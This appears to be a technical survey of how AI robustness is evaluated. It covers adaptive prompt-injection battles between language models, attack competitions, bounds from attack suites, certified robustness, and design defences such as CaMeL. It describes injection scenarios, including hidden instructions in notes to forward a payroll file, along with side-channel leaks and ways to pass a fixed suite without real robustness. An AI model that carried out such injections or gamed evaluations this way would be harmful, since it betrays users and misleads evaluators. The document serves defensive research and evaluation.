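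Knowing more about the defence did not always help the attacker. In a separate test on three scenarios, an attacker succeeded in 57.4 per cent of battles against defenders that forgot earlier rounds and 31.5 per cent against defenders that remembered them. When Jain and her co-authors gave the attacker instructions written for a defender with a memory, its success rate fell to 14.8 per cent. An evaluator who ran only a badly adapted attack like this one would overestimate the defence.

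An average also hides weaknesses that differ between models, so separate results for each scenario are more useful to someone deploying an assistant. In a larger follow-up with Opus as the attacker, attacks in the password scenario succeeded against Opus in 38 of 60 battles and against Gemini in 12. Attacks in the paper-review scenario never succeeded against Opus but succeeded against Gemini in 47 of 60 battles. Adding a paragraph instructing defenders to distrust later additions to a document reduced successes in the review scenario from 13 to 0 out of 45, but left successes in the password scenario at 18 out of 45.

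### Competitions and hidden scenarios

People can also write new attacks. In March and April 2026, Jain and her co-authors ran an open competition in which teams submitted 21 attack programs and 20 defence programs. A defence program controls what the model receives and what happens to its output, but every team had to use the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b. The teams practised on ten public scenarios, and the final scores came from the main benchmark's 21 scenarios, which the organisers had withheld.

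In the final, attackers succeeded in 5.7 per cent of battles against the best defence program and 32.2 per cent against the worst, although both used the same underlying model. The median team answered 96.6 per cent of ordinary requests helpfully at the first attempt, so most teams had not achieved security by refusing everything. However, these requests came from the practice scenarios and may have tested other versions of the programs.

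Keeping scenarios hidden stops teams from tuning their programs to the final test. But the organisers have now published the scenarios, so the next competition will need new ones. For each new scenario, people have to review the idea, write a program to check the answers, and adjust the difficulty in trial runs. The earlier trials used GPT models, which may have favoured the kinds of weakness those models have.

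Keeping a test hidden also makes its errors harder to find, because only its owners can inspect it. In one scenario, the checking program ignored answers containing certain words so that it wouldn't count refusals as leaks. One of those words was part of the protected email address, so the program could miss a real leak. Jain and colleagues reported this error themselves, and publishing the checks lets other researchers look for more.

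In other competitions, people write the attacks themselves, as in the contest on the twelve defences, but the same people may not return to attack the next model. Organisers often save the winning texts for reuse, and these become a fixed input set, like the Gray Swan Arena injections that Kurakin and colleagues replayed.

### Strength or comparability

The tests renew different things, and someone has to pay for the renewal.

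| Test | What changes | Who or what changes it | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A³ | the attack program, for each defence | a search program | 40 minutes to 26 hours of search per defence on one graphics processor |
| AutoAE | nothing after construction | anyone who rebuilds the suite | up to 1,000 attack steps per image |
| AutoAdvExBench's agents | the attack code, for each defence | a language model | 0.51 to 3.74 dollars per defence |
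| Adaptive Adversaries | the attack text, in every round | three language models | about 110 million tokens for 945 battles |
| The 2026 competition | the attack and defence programs | 21 attack and 20 defence submissions | 18,422 final battles, plus the organisers' work |

Stronger adaptation makes scores harder to compare. One defence may score better than another because its attacker searched for three seconds instead of thirty, and one language model may have a lower attack success rate than another because its attacker was less skilled. Evaluators can fix the attacker's version, information and number of attempts, and report the success rate after several numbers of attempts, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.5. This makes the scores comparable, but only for that attacker.

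An attack algorithm left unchanged for several years goes stale, as a fixed attack suite does. The 2021 version of A³ can combine the parts on its list in new ways, but it can't use a loss invented in 2026. Defenders can also tune their defences against it, as they can with AutoAttack. PAIR and TAP still write new text for each model, but by 2026 developers had had two years to study them. A frozen language-model attacker may also become unavailable, because companies change and withdraw their models.

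Adaptive tests could report results in two columns, as RobustBench does. The first would give each model's result against a frozen attacker with a fixed budget, so that models could be ranked on the same test. The second would give the worst result anyone has obtained within the threat model, along with the attacker and the effort it took. Readers could then see how thoroughly each score has been tested, which RobustBench's table doesn't show.

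## What a fixed suite can guarantee about future attacks

New attacks can lower the worst accuracy known for a model, but they can't raise it. A fixed suite's result therefore remains an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy whatever attacks come later, although most readers want a lower bound.

### A suite score can only fall

Let $U(A)$ be a classifier's accuracy under a suite $A$, counted image by image, and let $R$ be its true robust accuracy on the same images. For any new attack $b$ within the threat model,

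$$R \le U(A \cup \{b\}) \le U(A)$$

An image counts toward the classifier's score only if every attack in the suite fails on it. Adding $b$ can only remove images from that count, which gives the second inequality. The first holds because $R$ already covers every allowed change, including any that $b$ finds.

A published score of 52 per cent is a permanent upper bound: the model's true robust accuracy is at most 52 per cent, whatever attacks come later. No number of failed attacks can show that it is at least 52 per cent. A suite can establish robust accuracy exactly only when the score is zero, as it was for Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which fell to 0.00 per cent under AutoAttack and could not be lowered by later attacks.

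The bound holds only if the network and the test images stay the same and the attacks respect the threat model. The first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" changed the images more than the threat model allowed, so the best known accuracy rose again when the attackers corrected their error. The bound is also less exact for randomized classifiers and language models, because an input that succeeds once may fail the next time, and the judges that decide whether an attack succeeded make mistakes.

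For language models, the matching figure is the share of requests on which at least one attack has worked. Adding an attack can raise this share but never lower it. An average over attacks, like HarmBench's, would fall if the added attack never worked, even though the model would be as vulnerable as before.

### How two defences change places

An upper bound for each of two defences doesn't establish which is more robust. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the amounts by which a suite overestimates them, then

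$$U_1 - U_2 = (R_1 - R_2) + (g_1 - g_2)$$

The lead in the table combines a real difference in robustness with a difference in how poorly the suite attacked each defense, and readers can't separate the two from the scores alone. In 2020, Croce and Hein reported a large reversal in the ranking of defenses on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation radius.

| Network | Published | AutoAttack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
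| Zhang and Xu (2020) | 68.7% | 36.45% | 32.25 |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 62.5% | 59.53% | 2.97 |

The first network went from 6.2 points ahead to 23.1 points behind. Both published figures were still correct upper bounds, but the ranking they implied was wrong. MeanSparse's lead over the original networks, this time measured with AutoAttack, later disappeared in the same way.

A ranking of two defences is guaranteed to hold under future attacks only if a lower bound on one defence's robust accuracy is above an upper bound on the other's. Attacks never supply lower bounds, so running more of them on both defences can make a ranking more plausible but can't guarantee it.

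### Passing a public suite with no robustness

A defender who knows the test can pass it without making the model more robust. If the test is a fixed set of inputs, a block-list is enough. Suppose a suite contains 500 stored jailbreaks and the defender blocks any message identical to one of them. The attack success rate on the suite falls to zero, but an attacker who changes one word gets past the block-list and faces the same model as before.

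A defender can't stop a fixed suite of attack algorithms with a list of inputs, but can disrupt the algorithms' search. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest for models that tell birds from bicycles, starting with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. They expected some entrants to tailor defences to those attacks, and wrote such a defence themselves to show how easy this was. Their defence adds a little random noise to the image, runs the ordinary network on it, and outputs 1 for the winning class and 0 for the other.

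The defence completely stopped two of the three attacks, which were both black-box attacks that alter individual pixels.

- One sees only the model's final answer and looks for the smallest change by walking along the boundary between the classes. The noise moves the boundary slightly at every query, so the attack loses its way.
- The other, SPSA, estimates the gradient from small differences in the model's probabilities. If a change lowers the probability of "bird" from 0.80 to 0.79, that tells the attack which way to go. After rounding, both values are 1.

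An attacker with the code could delete the rounding step and average over the noise. The rounding would give AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks zero gradients and leave Square Attack with no score to improve. RobustBench's entry rules exclude this defence for both its zero gradients and its randomness, but someone who runs the suite without those rules could get a high score that isn't evidence of robustness.

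The third attack in the warm-up tries every rotation and shift of the image on a fixed list. Brown and colleagues note that a defender can't cheat against it. An exhaustive search has no search strategy for a defender to disrupt, and if it fails, no other attack limited to the same changes can succeed. A list of rotations and shifts can be short enough to search this way, but there are far too many possible combinations of pixel changes, or possible English prompts, to try them all.

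### No successes in 300 attempts

Evaluators often report an attack success rate with a margin of error. The margin accounts for random variation in sampling, but not for the possibility that a better attack exists.

Suppose an attack program generates prompts at random, and 300 independent prompts all fail. If the program's true success rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

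$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The program's success rate is therefore probably below 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives nearly the same answer.

| Independent attempts, all failures | Highest success rate left open |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 300 prompts are ten small variations on each of 30 templates, and all the variations of a template succeed or fail together, the evaluator has in effect made 30 attempts and the bound is 9.5 per cent. The bound also applies only to a single attempt. An attacker who sends a hundred prompts from a source with a 1 per cent success rate has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

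More attempts narrow the bound only for the source of prompts being tested. On GPT-5 Mini, AgentDojo's standard template never worked, but the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 75 per cent of cases. Running the template ten thousand more times would have given a very precise estimate of its success rate without making the search any less successful.

Image scores have the same two sources of error. A robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent on 10,000 photographs has a standard error of about 0.4 points, which measures how much the score might vary with other photographs of the same kind. A larger test set would reduce this error, but not the 2 to 3 points by which AutoAttack overestimated the MeanSparse networks' robust accuracy, because the suite would miss adversarial examples for the new photographs too.

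### Whether survival supports a forecast

A defence that has gone unbroken for a long time can seem likely to stay unbroken. Brown and colleagues applied this idea in their contest by proposing a large prize for the first defence to stay unbroken for 90 days.

Suppose, as a simple model, that successful attacks arrive at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per day, so that a defence survives $t$ days with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. By the same reasoning as for the 300 prompts, 90 days without a break rule out only rates above 3 breaks in 90 days, or one a month. The chance of surviving the next 90 days could therefore be as low as 5 per cent. After 900 days without a break, that chance would be at least 74 per cent. A confident forecast requires a defence to have already survived for many times the length of the forecast period.

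Even that assumes that people keep attacking at the same pace, and for most published defences nobody knows whether anyone has tried to break them. The contest's rules were meant to deal with this. Attackers would get the full source code and the trained model, and the first team to break a defence would win money. The organisers would publish all submitted adversarial images each week, and a new defence would have to withstand every earlier one before it could enter. Under these rules, 90 days would represent a known amount of effort.

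Broken defences are a poor guide to how long a typical defence lasts. "Ensemble everything everywhere" lasted three months and DUCAT about two years, but these intervals mostly reflect when somebody tried to attack them. The sample omits defences that nobody has attacked, which may be either stronger or less interesting. A usable estimate would need to count the hours of skilled work spent on attacks, including failed attacks, which researchers seldom publish.

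Past results are the best guide to future attacks when the models are adversarially trained image classifiers. Their scores have barely moved since AutoAttack appeared, so it is reasonable to expect the next attack to lower them by only a fraction of a point too. But that record covers one kind of network, so it doesn't support the same expectation for a classifier with a new component. It supports it even less for language models, where the attackers are often language models themselves and improve with every generation.

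### A lower bound that later attacks cannot change

A certificate provides what a suite lacks. No attack within the threat model can break an image that has a certificate for the correct answer, whoever invents the attack and whenever. The share of test images with such a certificate is the certified accuracy $C$, and

$$C \le R \le U(A)$$

Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained by Zhang and colleagues. Its two bounds are 93.32 and 93.96 per cent, so all future attacks together can break at most another 64 of the 10,000 images. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which proposed the method used to train that network, reports a similar gap for one of its MNIST networks, with an error rate of 6.05 per cent under PGD and a verified maximum of 7.02 per cent.

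The simplest way to get a certificate is interval bound propagation. The verifier sends the range that each input value could take through the network, rather than a single image, and works out the range of every result. Suppose a network with two inputs computes $a = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$ and $b = x_1 + x_2$, and the correct class leads by $b - a$.

| | Original | Range at radius 0.1 | Range at radius 0.2 |
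|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| $a$ | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| $b$ | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Lead, by intervals | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0 to 1.4 |
| Lead, exactly | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 |

At a radius of 0.1 the lead is always positive, so the verifier certifies the image. At 0.2 the lower end of the computed range reaches zero, so the verifier can't certify the image, although the true lead never drops below 0.4. The computed range is too wide because the method subtracts the largest $a$ from the smallest $b$, and no single input produces both. Such errors grow from layer to layer, and in a deep network they soon become too large for the bounds to be useful unless training has kept the ranges narrow.

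In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained networks with a two-part loss. One part makes the network copy an adversarially trained "teacher" on attacked images, and the other penalises bad worst cases in the intervals. A more precise verifier then checks the trained network. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results alongside those of SortNet, an older, specially designed network.

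| Network | Radius | Ordinary images | Certified | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| Melis and colleagues | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| Their teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | about 0% | 41.99% |
| SortNet | 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | – |

At the usual radius of 8/255, future attacks can lower the certified network's AutoAttack score by at most 0.85 points. The teacher is probably more robust than its student, but the verifier ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and couldn't certify the teacher on any of them. A verifier's failure to certify a network is therefore little evidence that the network is weak.

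SortNet gets its certificates from a limit on how fast its outputs can change. A network is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than $L$ times that distance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, give the resulting radius, which for l-infinity changes is

$$r = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{2L}$$

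If $L$ is 1, a change of 8/255 lowers the top score by at most 8/255 and raises the runner-up by at most as much, so any lead above 16/255 is safe. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of this kind the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. These methods are hard to apply to language models, which are usually transformers. Brau and colleagues explain that a transformer's attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. They know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of image networks.

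SortNet's certificate establishes at least one ranking that no future attack can reverse. It guarantees that SortNet's robust accuracy is at least 40.39 per cent, while that of Zhang and Xu's network, once reported as 68.7 per cent, is at most 36.45 per cent.

The best adversarially trained network scores 73.71 per cent on RobustBench, so attackers would have to lower its score by more than 33 points before SortNet was certain to be more robust. Past corrections to the scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks have been hundreds of times smaller. That network is almost certainly more robust than SortNet, so a user who chose SortNet would probably give up a lot of robustness to get a smaller amount that is proven. The network also labels 93.68 per cent of ordinary images correctly, compared with 54.84 per cent for SortNet.

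### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can produce certificates for almost any classifier, because it never looks inside. The defender adds random Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. Let $p_1$ be a lower limit on the winning class's share of the votes and $p_2$ an upper limit on the runner-up's. The answer then cannot change within an l2 radius of

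$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose the defender classifies 300 noisy copies and all come out as "cat". By the calculation for the 300 failed prompts, at least 99 per cent of all possible noisy copies would probably do the same. With $p_1 = 0.99$, $p_2 = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58.

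Three hundred noise draws support a claim about every attack within the radius because the defender generates the noise. An attacker can move the image the noise is centred on, but the formula already allows for any such move. The 300 prompts don't support a similar claim because a new attacker could take prompts from an entirely different source.

The guarantee is still only probable, and certifying one image may take thousands of runs of the classifier. More noise allows larger radii but usually makes the classifier less accurate close to the image. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, and 12.5 per cent at a radius of 2.0 with the larger of two noise levels. Lipschitz networks reach similar figures at smaller l2 radii without sampling. *LipNeXt*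 (2026) includes a comparison in which a Lipschitz network with 236 million parameters has 64.8 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 47.1 per cent at 108/255 (about 0.42).

These l2 figures don't establish robustness at the usual l-infinity radius of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is an l2 change of 1.74, well outside a certified radius of 0.75. That certificate covers all l-infinity changes only if they are no larger than about 3.5/255.

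### What a certificate leaves out

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that users will take "certified" to mean more than the mathematics supports. Their first objection is that a certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct. For example, a classifier that labels every image a cat would get a certificate for every image.

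This does no harm in a benchmark, because evaluators know the correct labels and count only correct answers, but the operator of a working system doesn't have those labels. If an attacker has turned a cat into a "dog", the altered image may be far enough from the boundary to get its own certificate, and the operator would see "dog" as a certified answer. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the operator can't use a certificate to determine whether someone has tampered with an image. But if the original image had a certificate for a radius of 8/255, an attacker limited to 8/255 can't have changed the answer.

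The guarantee also holds only within the threat model. A rotated photograph may look normal and still be far outside the certified ball. Certified radii are often so small that even imperceptible changes can exceed them. The balls around the test images also contain almost none of the inputs a system might receive, as Brown and colleagues calculated for ImageNet. The certificates described here cover only altered inputs, so they don't protect against tampering with the training data or theft of the model.

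Publishing certificates may even help attackers, since they can skip images within the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They also point to differential privacy, a method for releasing statistics with a proven limit on what they reveal about any one person. Its proofs were sound, but attackers exploited rounding errors in the programs that implemented them, and certified classifiers use the same kind of arithmetic.

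They accept that a partial guarantee is better than none, but fear that operators who trust it will neglect other protections. This criticizes how people present and use certificates. The inequality still holds, and a certified accuracy published with its radius and norm is still the only kind of image score here that a later attack can't lower.

### Guarantees from the design of an agent

A jailbreak or an injection can be any text, so certifying a model against small changes to a prompt would not cover every attack. Researchers have proved robustness bounds for sequence classifiers when an attacker makes a limited number of edits, but a rewritten injection may share almost no words with the original. For agents, a defender can instead accept that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and limit the consequences.

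Narisetty and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Filters for malicious input didn't solve the problem. Programmers solved it by fixing the structure of the query before adding the user's text, so the text could no longer act as a command. A prompt has no such structure to fix, so the separation has to happen outside the language model.

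CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known example. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it labels every piece of data with its source and who may read it. An ordinary program checks the labels before every tool use. On AgentDojo, an agent with CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. No injections of the kind CaMeL guards against succeeded, but the agent with CaMeL used nearly three times as much text as the undefended one.

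Suppose a user asks an agent to send some meeting notes to the person named in them, but an attacker has added an instruction to the notes to forward the payroll file too. The user's request contains no such step, so the program blocks it, however persuasive the wording. The attacker could instead change the colleague's email address. The address carries a label showing that it came from the notes, so a strict policy would make the agent ask the user before sending anything there, while a looser policy would allow the message. The guarantee holds for every possible injection, but it rules out only the actions that the policy forbids.

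The zero in CaMeL's test is a score on a fixed benchmark, so it could go stale like any other. CaMeL's more lasting result is its argument that certain actions are impossible whatever the model reads. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) turns such an argument into a computer-checked proof. Its central theorem is a form of noninterference, which roughly means that changing the untrusted data cannot change what happens in the trusted part of the program. Because a language model's output is random, the theorem compares probabilities of outcomes. One version holds even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The theorem covers the program that runs the agent, so there is no separate implementation that could differ from what was proved. It does not cover what someone could learn from whether the program finishes.

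Narisetty and colleagues describe several other gaps in designs of this type.

- **Labels.** The program has to treat some source as trusted, usually the user. If an attacker tricks the user into pasting a harmful text into the chat, the text arrives with a trusted label. In one system, data whose label someone forgot to set also counts as trusted.
- **Side channels.** Information can leak through permitted actions. If an agent opens a certain web page only when a private file contains the word "merger", the owner of that page learns something about the file from the visit. CaMeL's designers demonstrated leaks of this general type against their own system.
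- **Policies.** Somebody has to write down what each task permits. Progent lets a language model do this, which gives an attacker another model to fool.

The designs also don't cover harm that involves no forbidden action. If a user asks for a summary of product reviews and an attacker has planted false ones, the agent may write a misleading summary while using only permitted tools. Jailbreaks are outside the threat model because the attacker is the user, whom the program trusts.

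Strict separation limits what an agent can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the rule behind several such designs: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. An agent that looks up train times can work under this rule, but an assistant meant to carry out reasonable requests in email cannot, because its job is to act on untrusted text. According to the paper, general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so their developers have to rely on attack tests, which provide only upper bounds on robustness.
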